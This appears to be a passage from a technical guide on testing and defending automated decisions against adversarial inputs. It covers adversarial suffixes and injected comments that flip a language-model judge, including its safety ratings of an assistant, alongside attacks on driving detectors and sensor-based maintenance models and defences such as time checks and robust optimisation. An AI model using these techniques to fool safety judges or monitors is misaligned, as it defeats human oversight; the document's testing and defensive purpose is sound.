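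Liu and colleagues sent all their requests to Jev 1.13, so *FlipJev* does not show whether its suffixes work on other models. The suffixes seem to exploit a quirk of Jev that another model, or a later version, may not have. One of them reads "is 'no' accurate for category of question below", which is neither a command nor an argument. Shuffling the words of the suffixes, or removing "no" or "false" from those that had it, reduced the flip rate to zero. TypeSafe has since released Jev 1.14, and *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that the two versions differ in how they respond to another kind of change. Reordering the options in a set of legal exam questions made version 1.13 lose 21.7% of its correct answers and version 1.14 lose 17.9%.

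Evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer between language models that write text. Liu and colleagues cite well-known work in which adversarial suffixes transferred between models, and a later study of 13 open models in which they transferred poorly and inconsistently.

An attacker could use any of many open models as a surrogate for Jev. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the open models' accuracy ranged from 48% to 79%, and Jev's was 78%. But two models with similar accuracy don't necessarily make the same mistakes. To find out whether they do, a tester has to choose an attack using some models and try it on others. Lan and colleagues did this with altered images, using five models to help choose them and then testing them on 12 more.

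### From forecasts to language models

An attack on a forecast usually can't be reused on a language model. For example, lowering a river gauge by 0.3 metres has no equivalent in a written complaint. But the two systems can share the weaknesses that made the attack possible. The studies so far suggest four conditions to look for: an input that the attacker can write to, a fixed rule that a program applies automatically, an output that the attacker can move far enough, and the chance to make many attempts. Nobody has tested whether these conditions predict which systems are vulnerable.

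The evidence is strongest for the importance of which input the attacker can write to. In the traffic study, access to more of the reports made a much larger difference than access to the controller's gradients. *FlipJev* tested Jev on judging whether a software assistant had behaved safely, where the attacker could write only in text from outside sources, such as an email the assistant had read. Liu and colleagues found a suitable place for the attacker's text in 471 of 571 records in one dataset and 403 of 500 in another. The field also matters. A request for a certain answer lowered the probability of the right answer by 8.4 percentage points when placed in the developer's question, but by less than 0.3 points when placed in the email being judged.

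A fixed rule determines whether a shift in the output flips a decision. In the same safety test, Jev gave each record a score from 0 to 4, and a score of 2 or more counted as unsafe. On one dataset, the suffix lowered the score by 0.37 on average but flipped only 1 of 30 decisions. A suffix from the other dataset lowered the scores by a similar amount. Liu and colleagues count this as transfer, but a shift of that size would change few decisions under this rule.

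Attacks on language models are mostly untested in systems where a program automatically acts on the output. In the traffic study, the simulated lights changed and vehicles waited longer. *FlipJev* recorded changed answers, but no program acted on them. Liu and colleagues mention a study that attacks test cases from 228 real applications of Jev, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

A wide margin protects a decision made from a forecaster's output if the attacker can move that output only a little, but it gives less protection when the attacker can write text. In *JevBreak*, Birur and colleagues found that a confidence threshold does not reliably stop attacks that add text. In *FlipJev*, a suffix of seven tokens (words or pieces of words) changed an answer from 99% yes to 77% no. Arguments can cause equally large swings, and *JevOut* (2026) reports that natural-sounding context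 can also flip decisions. But the *FlipJev* suffixes contain no argument, so a model that ignored arguments could still be vulnerable.

Repeated queries help an attacker who has to search. On three emails, random edits to a suffix, made without using Jev's answers, never raised the probability of "no" above 0.07. With the same limit of 1,500 requests, a search that used the answers flipped the decision on one email and raised the probability to 0.48 on the other two. But the attacker doesn't always have to send those queries to the system they want to fool. The traffic attacker who always reported the maximum queue needed no queries, and the best *FlipJev* suffix worked on five new tasks without further search. A company that limits requests to its own claims program could still be vulnerable to someone who has practised on another program that uses the same model. It is still unknown whether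 practising on a different model would be enough for suffixes like these.

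## Testing whether a decision can be flipped and whether it matters

In a flip test, the tester runs a system on past cases, alters the inputs within the limits of the threat model, and counts how many correct decisions change. The count alone doesn't show whether the new decisions are wrong or whether they lead to a different outcome.

### The procedure

1. Run the system on unaltered past inputs. For each case, record the model's output, the action and the margin.
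2. Keep only the cases in which the action was correct.
3. Run the same inputs again without changing anything, and count how many decisions change anyway.
4. Make random changes as large as the attack's, with as many tries per case as the attack gets, and count the flips.
5. Attack each case within the perturbation budget, and run every successful input several more times to check that the flip recurs.
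6. Report suppressions as a share of the correct decisions to act, and false triggers as a share of the correct decisions not to act.
7. Repeat the attack with smaller and larger budgets, and plot the flip rate against the average movement of the output.

Steps 3 and 4 are the controls. The repeat run measures how unstable the system is without an attacker, and the random changes show whether the attack does better than noise of the same size. For text, a neutral note of similar length can replace the random change.

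The plot in step 7 shows whether an attack flips decisions efficiently or only changes the output. If two attacks both move a flood forecast by 0.05 metres on average, but one flips 6% of decisions and the other 2%, the first is better at moving forecasts across the decision threshold.

*Off the Rails* (2026) shows why the random control matters. It uses a printed patch placed in the scene to attack models that score possible paths for a self-driving car. On one recorded drive, the designed patch had a 100% success rate on all four models. A patch of random texture also had a 100% success rate on one of them, so the success rate on that model does not measure the quality of the attack. The random patch still left the collision rate unchanged on all four models.

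### Twelve flips in 200 decisions

Suppose a tester has 200 correct decisions from a flood alarm. The attack flips 12 of them, random changes of equal size flip 5, and the repeat run flips none. With $n$ decisions and a measured rate $\hat p$, the 95% Wilson interval, which also works for small counts, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

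| | Flips | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0–1.9% |
| Random changes | 5 of 200 | 2.5% | 1.1–5.7% |
| Attack | 12 of 200 | 6.0% | 3.5–10.2% |

The tester ran the attack and the noise on the same decisions, so the overlap between the last two intervals doesn't show whether the attack flips more decisions than noise does. A better test compares the number of decisions that only the attack flipped with the number that only noise flipped. If all 5 decisions flipped by noise are among the 12 flipped by the attack, these counts are 7 and 0, and a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.016. If the two sets don't overlap, the counts are 12 and 5 and the p-value is 0.14, which is weak evidence. The tester therefore has to record which decisions flipped as well as how many.

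Each of the 12 altered inputs proves that somebody can flip its decision within the budget, whatever the p-value, as long as the flip recurs. The test does not prove that the other 188 decisions are safe, since a better attack might flip some of them. The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which 200 decisions the tester picked. The 5 flips caused by noise also matter in themselves, because ordinary measurement errors of that size could cause them without an attacker.

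### Manipulation or a justified change

Tampering with a river gauge changes the reading without changing the river, so if it flips a correct decision, the new decision is clearly wrong. Added text is harder to judge because it may also be evidence, as with the customer's claim that an employee had already agreed to a refund.

In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) define manipulation without judging the new decision on its merits. The question fixes a rule $R$, the case record supplies the facts $F$, and the correct decision is $D^* = R(F)$. Some sources, such as a designated reviewer, are authorised to change the facts, while others, such as an anonymous commenter, are not. A change of decision is legitimate only if it can be traced to an authorised change of fact, and any other change is a manipulation. If outsiders' comments add no facts, $R$ and $F$ stay the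 same, and so does $D^*$. A model that was right before the comments and changes its decision after them must therefore be wrong.

Their attack, LEVER, looks for comments of this kind. A language model writes comments that reinterpret a recorded fact, add a step of reasoning, reframe the criterion in the question, or argue for a wrong answer. A second language model, which isn't given the right answer, rejects any comment that adds a fact, gives a command or claims authority. The attacker can add up to ten comments, which the program labels as external, and can make 100 requests per case.

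The main test used about 220 questions that Jev had answered correctly, taken from three public benchmarks. The last column counts only attacks whose added text passed a check by another language model not used in the search.

| | Flip rate | Flip rate after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Same request repeated | 1.4% | – |
| Neutral note | 1.4% | – |
| JevOut, an earlier attack | 56.6% | 10.9% |
| LEVER | 34.7% | 30.1% |

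JevOut looks much stronger than LEVER until the check removes added facts, which appeared in 99 of JevOut's 125 successes. The comparison is imperfect because JevOut was given the film-review questions in a different format. Two graduate students also examined 30 random successes from each attack and agreed that 17 of JevOut's and none of LEVER's contained a new fact.

LEVER's figure of 34.7% counts only answers that crossed the decision boundary by at least a tenth of the scale. Counting every crossing raises it to 44.9%, which is more relevant for a program that acts right at the boundary. After the check, the attack worked on 59.7% of questions about long stories, 17.6% of yes-or-no reading questions and 15.5% of film reviews. Wang, Chi and Jiang suggest that questions about long stories leave more room for interpretation.

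The repeat control is weaker evidence against luck than it looks, because it used one extra request per question, while the search could use dozens and keep the best result. Stronger evidence is that 72 of the 75 successful inputs flipped the decision on all five further requests. The paper's leading example is less convincing because Jev's original answer was only just correct. Two comments raised Jev's rating of a sarcastic film review from 0.50, which is exactly on the boundary between two levels, to 2.01 on a scale from 0 to 4. This changed "negative" to "neutral".

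To apply the definition, a tester can run the model on the record with only the authorised updates, then add the outsiders' comments and run it again. If the decisions differ, the comments caused the change. Comparing only the decisions before and after all the additions can miss this. Suppose a shop has refused a refund, and the courier then confirms that the parcel is lost, which entitles the customer to the refund. The seller adds a comment arguing that the shop's policy doesn't cover this kind of loss, and the program still refuses. The decision looks unchanged, although the comment blocked a refund that was due.

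### New evidence that nobody has checked

Suppose the program has refused a refund because the shop's record shows that a vase was delivered undamaged. The customer then sends a photograph of a broken vase, and the model's output changes to support a refund. Nobody has checked the photograph, and customers have no authority to change the record. Under the definition, the new decision is a manipulation, even if the vase did arrive broken.

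Wang, Chi and Jiang accept this consequence. Their definition depends on where a change came from, not on whether it is true. They recommend having an authorised reviewer check comments that point out a real error. If the reviewer confirms the damage, the same refund becomes legitimate.

This is a sensible rule for what a program may do on its own, but it doesn't tell a tester which decision is right. The argument that a flip must be wrong applies only to comments that add no facts, and the photograph adds one. A tester should count such cases separately as unverified changes, and check whether the program holds them for a person to review. Holding them could also suppress a warranted alarm, for example if a resident reports that the river is already over its banks and the town waits for an official to confirm it.

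The definition is also of little use when the outsider writes the record itself, as with a complaint or an insurance claim, because there is no trusted version of the case to compare it with.

### When a flip changes the outcome

A wrong decision may do little harm if the system soon corrects it. A traffic controller that picks a bad light setting can choose again ten seconds later, but an insurer may never recover money it has paid out. A town can switch off a flood siren that sounded by mistake, but a warning that comes after the flood is useless. Errors can also build up over a series of decisions. Tang and Zheng note that when each decision changes the situation, a model's accuracy at each step is a weak guide to the final result.

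The bound on regret limits the cost of flipping a single price-based schedule. For a series of decisions, the tester has to run the rest of the system. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) distinguishes model-level from system-level tests. For a self-driving car, a model-level test checks whether the detector recognises a stop sign, and a system-level test checks whether the car stops.

### Hidden stop signs

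Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found a large gap between hiding a stop sign from an object detector and making a car run it. They printed stop signs with adversarial patterns, filmed them from different distances, and measured how often object detectors missed them. They then fed these miss rates into a simulated car with software for tracking objects, planning and control. The strongest attack hid the sign in 71.2% of cases on average. At 25 to 35 miles per hour, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs, none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign.

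The attacks worked best when the sign was far away. As the car approached, the detector found the sign again and the tracking software kept track of it while the car still had room to stop. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter, from where the detector first detects the sign to the last point where the car can stop. They also trained the patterns on the mix of sign sizes that appear in view from a moving car. The table shows the results before and after this change, at the highest speed tested for each detector.

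| Detector | Hidden, all distances | Hidden, distances that matter | Car runs the stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% (25 mph) |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 100% (30 mph) |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 100% (35 mph) |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average across the speeds tested. An attack that fails at system level may therefore just have the wrong target, so a tester should redesign it to target the system-level outcome before declaring the system safe.

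The original findings of zero violations are also uncertain. Each comes from ten runs, so its Wilson interval extends to 28%. The simulation dropped detections independently in each frame, whereas real misses probably cluster. If the detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance of missing any given six frames in a row is about 5%. With clustered misses, that chance could be much higher, and the tracker would drop the sign more often. With other tracking and braking settings, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average, though only when the car braked gently. An existing attack that hides pedestrians caused collisions in about 47% of runs even before the redesign.

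*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 result as a reason to test attacks on real hardware. Wang, Xie and colleagues had already tested attacks using printed signs on four recent commercial car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, both on the same car, worked in all three.

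Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make it see a false sign, the attacker needs to succeed only once. If the attack succeeds with probability $x$ at each of $m$ independent moments, the chances are

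$$\text{hiding a sign: } x^m \qquad \text{showing a false sign: } 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With $x$ at 0.5 and $m$ at 5, the attacker hides a sign 3% of the time and shows a false one 97% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues used a version of this formula to recalculate the results of an earlier paper that had proposed both kinds of attack. Hiding had looked stronger in that paper, but with the cars' memory included, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for false signs. The formula assumes that success at one moment is independent of success at the next, so it underestimates hiding if a pattern that works at one moment usually works at the next. The tests on real cars took place at 5 miles per hour, which gave the cars extra time to spot each sign, and they recorded only what the dashboard displayed.

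A car without such a memory could behave differently, so each direction needs its own test on the actual system. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests both directions in simulation for cars that share sensor data. Falsified data made a car brake on 9 of 12 clear roads, cutting its speed by 52% within a second. Data that falsely placed a stopped vehicle outside the car's lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. The intervals for the two rates (47–91% and 17–69%) overlap, and the samples are too small to show which direction is easier.

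### Choosing the moment to attack

In a long series of decisions, most flips may not matter. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed this with programs that had learned to play Atari games. In Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way is harmless while the ball is far away, but costs a point when the ball is about to arrive. Their attacker measures how much the program cares about its next move,

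$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a),$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in situation $s$. The attacker alters the picture only when $c(s)$ is above a set value, and tries to make the program pick the action it likes least. Across five games, attacking a quarter of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

This attacker looks for confident decisions, whereas an attacker with a small budget usually looks for narrow margins, where a wrong choice often does little harm. A tester with a simulator can find the steps where a wrong action matters without running any attack, by forcing the wrong action at one step, letting the system continue normally, and comparing the final result with that of a clean run.

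Lin and colleagues also lured the programs into a chosen situation. The attacker predicts what the screen will show after different series of moves and picks the series that ends closest to the target. It then induces the program to make the first move in that series, and plans again. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps ahead. A test that scores each decision separately would miss this attack, because each wrong move may look harmless.

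In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested occasional attacks on two simulated self-driving systems, at fixed intervals rather than chosen moments. Blurring the camera images at every step cut one system's driving score from 100 to 0.1, and blurring them only about twice a second still cut it to 36. The other system scored 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 in three of the 18 attacked settings. The scores appear to be single runs on one route of 1,130 metres, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

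*ReasonBreak* (2026) handles this problem better. It subtracts the deviation that occurs without an attack, and counts a success only if the extra deviation stays above a threshold for several consecutive steps. This filters out brief wobbles that the car corrects.

### Common mistakes

- **Counting decisions that were already wrong.** Of the 300 questions in the main test of LEVER, Jev got 84 wrong before the attack began. Adding these to the 75 flips would give a "success rate" of 53% instead of 34.7%.
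- **Pooling the two directions.** Suppose the siren rightly sounded in 40 of the 200 flood-alarm cases, and 10 of the 12 flips silenced it. The attack then suppressed 25% of the warranted alarms and caused false triggers in 1.3% of the other cases. The pooled rate of 6% describes neither.
- **Testing only far from the threshold.** Two hundred dry days with forecasts near 1 metre say almost nothing about a siren that sounds at 4. The tester should deliberately include many close cases, then weight the results. If 30% of close cases flip and 1% of the others do, and close cases make up 4% of all decisions, the overall rate is 0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 2.2%.
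- **Testing only attackers who don't know about the defence.** Sahu and colleagues built a detector that correctly classified every image in their test, but they had trained it on the same three attacks, and they assumed that the attacker did not know about it. The tester should rerun the search with the defence switched on. When Wang, Chi and Jiang did this, warnings and markers in the prompt that had blocked 41–57% of recorded attacks reduced new successes by only 24–38%.

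## Protecting the decision

The town could protect its flood siren by removing the contractor's access to the gauge, changing the rule for sounding the siren, checking the forecast against other knowledge, training the model differently, or asking a person to confirm doubtful cases. Each defence reduces accuracy or takes extra time or labour, and an attacker who knows about it can adapt.

### Removing or authenticating inputs

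The contractor can alter one of three gauges, so the town could stop using that one. If this raised the typical forecast error from 10 to 14 centimetres, forecasts would be worse every day, but the protection would help only on the few days when somebody tampers. The town could instead make the gauge sign its readings cryptographically, so that nobody can alter them on their way to the model. But a signature only proves which device sent a reading, so an attacker who diverts water away from the gauge still produces a false reading with a valid signature.

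Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, tested defenses for a language model that orders maintenance for simulated jet engines. One check traced where each value in a work order came from. Attacks that planted a false part number, technician or service date in the manual succeeded 18% of the time without the check and never with it. An attack on the engine's sensor readings succeeded 54% of the time with or without the check, because the false readings came from the right sensors.

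An insurer that uses a model to judge claims has to show it the claimant's account of the damage. But the insurer can keep the claimant's text out of the question and the option descriptions, and take facts such as the policy's start date from its own records. The claimant can then attack only through the account.

### Changing the rule

Suppose the siren sounds when the forecast reaches 4.0 metres. The town adds a review band, so a duty officer decides whether to sound it when the forecast is between 3.8 and 4.2 metres. Before, an attacker could silence a correct alarm by lowering a forecast from 4.05 to 3.95 metres. Now the attacker has to lower it below 3.8 metres to avoid the officer.

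The band replaces one boundary with two, and each can be attacked. If the model underestimates a real flood at 3.83 metres, the officer might still catch it, but an attacker who lowers the forecast to 3.79 moves it out of the band, and the officer never sees it. Raising a forecast from 4.15 to 4.21 sounds the siren before the officer can review it. The band also adds work. If 30 of 1,000 forecasts fall inside it, the officer has 30 extra decisions to make. Those decisions require information that the attacker can't alter, such as a call to somebody at the bridge. A town that mainly fears suppressed alarms could place the band only between 3.8 and 4.0 metres, so that the siren sounds without delay for any forecast above 4.0.

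Another option is to wait for several crossings. If the town makes a new forecast every hour and requires three in a row at 4.0 metres or more, an attacker who wants a false trigger has to raise three forecasts, but the siren for a real flood sounds two hours late. The rule also makes suppression easier, because the attacker can restart the count by lowering every third forecast instead of having to lower every one that crosses the threshold, as under the original rule. Requiring any two of the last three forecasts to cross the threshold is more balanced, since it delays the alarm by only one hour and the attacker has to alter two forecasts in every three for either goal.

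Both rules rely on each forecast needing a fresh attack. If every forecast uses the last 12 hours of gauge readings, the next forecast still includes 11 of the contractor's 12 altered readings, so continuing the attack takes little extra work.

The town could also take the median of three independent forecasts. If they are 4.1, 4.2 and 4.4 metres and an attacker lowers the last one to 3.0, the median is still 4.1 and the siren sounds. The average would have fallen to 3.77. With one corrupted source, the median always stays between the other two forecasts, so the attacker needs to corrupt two sources to move it freely. But corrupting one can be enough if the other two forecasts are on opposite sides of the siren's threshold. If the forecasts are 3.9, 4.1 and 4.4, lowering the highest to 3.0 moves the median from 4.1 to 3.9, and the siren doesn't sound.

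| Rule | To cause a false trigger | To suppress an alarm | Everyday cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast at 4.0 m | Raise one forecast | Lower every forecast that crosses | – |
| Three in a row | Raise three in a row | Lower one in three | Two hours' delay |
| Two of the last three | Raise two in three | Lower two in three | One hour's delay |
| Median of three sources | Corrupt two, or one if the others disagree | The same | Two more sources |

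The sources also have to be independent. Three models that read the same gauge will all be wrong if the gauge is wrong, and models trained on the same records may be vulnerable to the same input change.

### Setting alarm thresholds as a game

The flood threat model includes a check that compares each gauge with the level the others suggest. A low alarm threshold on such a check leaves the attacker little room but causes more false alarms. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, chose these thresholds by treating the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. The defender sets a threshold $\tau_s$ for each sensor $s$. The attacker, who knows all the thresholds, then alters a limited number of sensors as harmfully as possible without setting off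 an alarm. The defender solves

$$\min_{\tau}\ \max_{s}\ D_s(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad FA(\tau) \le FA(\bar\tau) + \gamma,$$

where $D_s$ is how far the attacker can shift the reading of critical sensor $s$, $FA$ is the number of false alarms, $\bar\tau$ is the original set of thresholds and $\gamma$ is the number of extra false alarms the defender will accept.

Suppose the town checks two gauges, each with a threshold of 0.4 metres, and an attacker can alter either one but not both. A one-metre change at gauge A moves the flood forecast by 0.5 metres, and the same change at gauge B moves it by 0.1 metres. The attacker picks gauge A and can move the forecast by up to 0.2 metres without exceeding the threshold.

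| | Threshold | Forecast shift without an alarm | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: gauge A | 0.4 m | 0.20 m | 3 |
| Before: gauge B | 0.4 m | 0.04 m | 4 |
| After: gauge A | 0.2 m | 0.10 m | 6 |
| After: gauge B | 0.9 m | 0.09 m | 1 |

The new thresholds halve the worst shift while keeping the total at seven false alarms a year. The algorithm of Ghafouri and colleagues makes the same kind of trade in small steps. It repeatedly computes the best stealthy attack, then lowers the threshold of the sensor where that attack does the most harm and raises the threshold where it does the least.

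Ghafouri and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated chemical plant, where an attack on the sensors could push the reactor's pressure past its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals within two hours. The algorithm tightened the check on the liquid level in one tank and relaxed the check on the reactor's temperature. They report that this substantially reduced the harm without adding false alarms. They also found that neural networks predicted sensor readings more accurately than linear models but were often more vulnerable to attack.

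The new thresholds were tested only with linear models, and the baseline was designed for one false alarm per hour, which is far too many for a siren. The algorithm may also stop at a local optimum. To use the method for a decision, a designer should replace $D_s$ with the harm from the decisions the attacker can flip.

### A maintenance check based on time

Arunkumar and colleagues check a model's output against the physical fact that each cycle an engine runs leaves it with one fewer before it fails. Their model estimates how many cycles remain and caps every estimate at 125, so the estimate for a healthy engine can stay at 125 for a long time before it starts to fall. A sudden jump in the estimate in either direction is therefore suspicious.

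For each engine, the check keeps the last $k$ estimates it accepted. If $f_i$ is an estimate made $j_i$ cycles ago, the check predicts the current value as

$$A = \text{median}_i\,(f_i - j_i)$$

and sends the case to a person if the new estimate differs from $A$ by more than a tolerance. (For upward jumps, it doesn't subtract the elapsed time from estimates near the cap. It also has a separate limit for estimates close to zero.) Suppose the last three estimates were 70, 69 and 67 cycles, made three, two and one cycles ago. Subtracting the elapsed time gives 67, 67 and 66, so $A$ is 67. With a tolerance of 20, the check accepts a new estimate of 52 but not one of 40 or 95.

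The operator chooses what share of an untampered engine's cases may go to a person on average, here 5%. When the check rejects an estimate, that estimate stays out of the history, so the check compares the next ones with older values and may reject them too. Arunkumar and colleagues account for this by setting the tolerance from the complete histories of untampered engines. Setting it from separate estimates ignored this effect and, with a history of five estimates, sent 14.0% of clean cases to a person. The corrected method guarantees the 5% average if future engines resemble those used to set the tolerance. It needs at least 19 engines for this, or 99 for a target of 1%.

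The maintenance decision depends on an interval extending 27.89 cycles on either side of the estimate. If the whole interval is above 60 cycles, the engine needs no action. The paper's formula calls for immediate maintenance when the whole interval is below 25, but the estimate would then have to be below −2.89, and the check would reject it. The results fit a different rule, which calls for maintenance when the lower end of the interval is below 25, that is, when the estimate is below about 53. The printed formula would be very hard to trigger falsely, but it would also almost never call for maintenance.

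### One sudden change

In the main test, the attacker gets one attempt against an engine with an untampered history. The attacker may shift the estimate by up to 65 cycles but must not set off the check. The table compares the check, using a history of 30 estimates, to a simpler one that only tests whether the estimate is physically possible. It gives false triggers as a share of cases where the engine is healthy, and suppressions as a share of cases where the engine is close to failure.

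| Data | False triggers, simple check | With time check | Suppressions, simple check | With time check | Clean cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated engines, one operating condition | 52.9% | 4.6% | 15.1% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Simulated engines, six conditions | 22.1% | 3.8% | 80.8% | 9.9% | 3.0% |
| Real compressor from the Porto metro | 99.8% | 10.4% | 50.0% | 18.3% | 7.5% |

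(The compressor test used a history of ten estimates.)

The first row covers 10,196 cases from 100 engines. The time check lowers the share of healthy cases with false triggers from 0.529 to 0.046, but it also sends 0.027 of clean cases to a person. The study is a preprint, and its main result comes from a simulated dataset. The compressor data are real but contain only two failures, too few for the 5% guarantee. On those data, the check exceeded the 5% target and stopped fewer suppressions. Its tolerance was 2.5 days, wider than the two days of remaining life at which the operator needs to act.

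### Gradual manipulation

A patient attacker can change the history that the check relies on. Suppose the last five estimates were all 100, the tolerance is 20, and normal ageing is small enough to ignore. The attacker lowers the next three estimates to 81. The check accepts each of them, and the median falls to 81. The next estimate can then be as low as 61 without raising an alarm.

An attacker who did this continuously caused false triggers in 63.8% of healthy cases, and the check never raised an alarm before the first false trigger. The rate was higher with shorter histories, at 86.8% for five estimates and 84.8% for ten, because fewer altered estimates are needed to shift them. With a history of five, a stricter tolerance sent 16.5% of clean cases to a person instead of 3.0%, but lowered the attacker's success rate only from 86.8% to 77.5%.

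The operator could keep the reference fixed between inspections, so that altered estimates can't move it. Updating it every 25 cycles reduced the attacker's success rate to 48.0%, from 63.8% with the ordinary rolling history. Updating it every 50 cycles raised the rate to 65.5%, because the reference no longer followed the engine closely. The best reference would be one the attacker can't influence at all, such as an engineer's measurements.

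In the study's main dataset, the check cut the suppression rate from 0.151 to 0 for attacks that make one sudden change, assuming they can move the estimate by at most 65 cycles. The check made no difference against the patient attacker, whose limit applies to the sensor readings instead. This attacker suppressed maintenance in 22.1% of cases close to failure with or without the check, because the estimate could rise gradually.

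The patient attacker was limited by how far changes to the readings could raise the estimate. They could lower it by a median of 67.0 cycles but raise it by a median of only 8.8. Arunkumar and colleagues don't explain the difference. The cap is probably a large part of the reason, since an estimate of 120 has little room to rise and a lot to fall. The medians cover test cases of all kinds, so they don't show how far an attacker can raise the estimate for an engine that is about to fail. Another model's estimates could also be easier to raise, so an operator shouldn't rely on this difference for protection.

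### Checking the action as well as the estimate

A false maintenance bulletin in the manual can cause the language model to order the wrong action without changing the estimate. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore added a check that applies the fixed rule to the interval and rejects any action that doesn't match the result. The language model gets one retry, and if that also fails, the case goes to a person. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

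| Protection | Planted text | Altered sensor readings | Clean decisions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that states the rule | 29% | 54% | – |
| Time check only | 26% | 8% | 8% |
| Action check only | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Both checks | 0% | 12% | 8% |

The zeros for planted text follow from the design because the check allows only the action that the fixed rule gives. The check doesn't cover the rest of the work order, so even with both checks, attacks that planted false part numbers, technicians or dates succeeded 16% of the time.

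The action check makes attacks on the sensors more successful. In 102 of 300 attacked cases, the language model chose an inspection although the false estimate called for immediate maintenance. The action check rejected this harmless choice and made the model follow the false estimate. It can also replace an inspection of a failing engine with no action. When an attacker quietly raised the estimates of failing engines, the expected cost was $840 per decision with both checks and $174 with the time check alone, assuming that a missed failure costs $50,000. Because two checks can do worse together than one, a designer who adds a second check should rerun the attacks on the whole system.

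### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Arunkumar and colleagues also compared the time check with three other defences, using a fixed attack and an adapted attack. The fixed attack applies the universal change to the readings that Basak and colleagues developed. The adapted attack looks for the best change that each defence will miss. The table shows the share of healthy cases in which each attack caused a false trigger.

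| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Reject estimates with high uncertainty | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Reject unusual sensor readings | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Time check | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The detector for unusual readings stopped the fixed attack every time, so a tester who ran only that attack would have picked it. But an attacker who knew its threshold defeated it half the time. The detector measures how far the readings are from normal ones, and changes small enough to pass can still move the estimate a long way. The time check limits how far the estimate itself can move.

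But the 4.6% is for one sudden change, and the patient attacker reached 63.8%. Adversarial training and the detector for unusual readings keep no history that an attacker could shift, so patience should help an attacker little against them. The time check may therefore be no better than either of them against a patient attacker. The cases behind these figures differ, so a fair comparison would require testing all the defences against the same patient attacker.

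### Training against prediction error

In the jet-engine study, adversarial training raised the typical error on clean data modestly, from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles. But the attacker can compute a new attack on the trained model, as the 48.5% result shows. Unlike a Lipschitz bound, adversarial training doesn't guarantee a limit on how far the output can move.

The usual training loss is also a poor match for many decisions. Squared error penalises an equal rise in every predicted electricity price, although this leaves the factory's schedule unchanged. Adversarial training on squared error therefore defends partly against harmless attacks. A designer could instead train on attacks that increase regret, using the smoothed solvers from decision-focused learning.

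### Optimising for a wrong forecast

A robust optimiser accepts that the forecast may be wrong and looks for a plan that loses less when it is. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, build this into both the solver and the training of the forecasting model. If $c'$ is the forecast cost and $x$ the plan, their solver picks the plan that minimises

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\lambda}\,(c'+\delta)\cdot x \;=\; c'\cdot x+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_*,$$

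where $\delta$ is the error in the forecast costs, $\lambda$ is the largest error the plan should withstand and $\lVert x\rVert_*$ is the dual norm. If $\lambda$ limits the root of the summed squared errors, the dual norm is the ordinary length of $x$, which is smaller when the plan spreads its electricity use over several hours.

In the earlier example, a factory needs 10 MWh in hour A or B, with forecast prices of 50.0 and 50.4 euros. If it can split the job and $\lambda$ is 1 euro, the robust solver puts 6.5 MWh in A and 3.5 in B. After an attack changes the forecasts to 50.3 and 50.2, the robust solver puts 4.6 MWh in A and 5.4 in B, while the ordinary solver moves all 10 from A to B.

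| Regret if the true prices are 48 and 60 | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solver | 0 euros | 120 euros |
| Robust solver | 42 euros | 64 euros |

The attack now adds 22 euros instead of 120, but the factory pays 42 euros even when nobody attacks. If the original forecasts are right, splitting the job costs only 1.4 euros.

If the factory can't split the job, the robust solver doesn't help. Both plans then have a length of 10, so the extra term adds the same amount to each, and the attack still flips the decision. Caunhye and colleagues' method is for plans that can vary continuously. It also keeps the constraints fixed, so it doesn't cover a false demand forecast that leads a grid operator to start too few generators.

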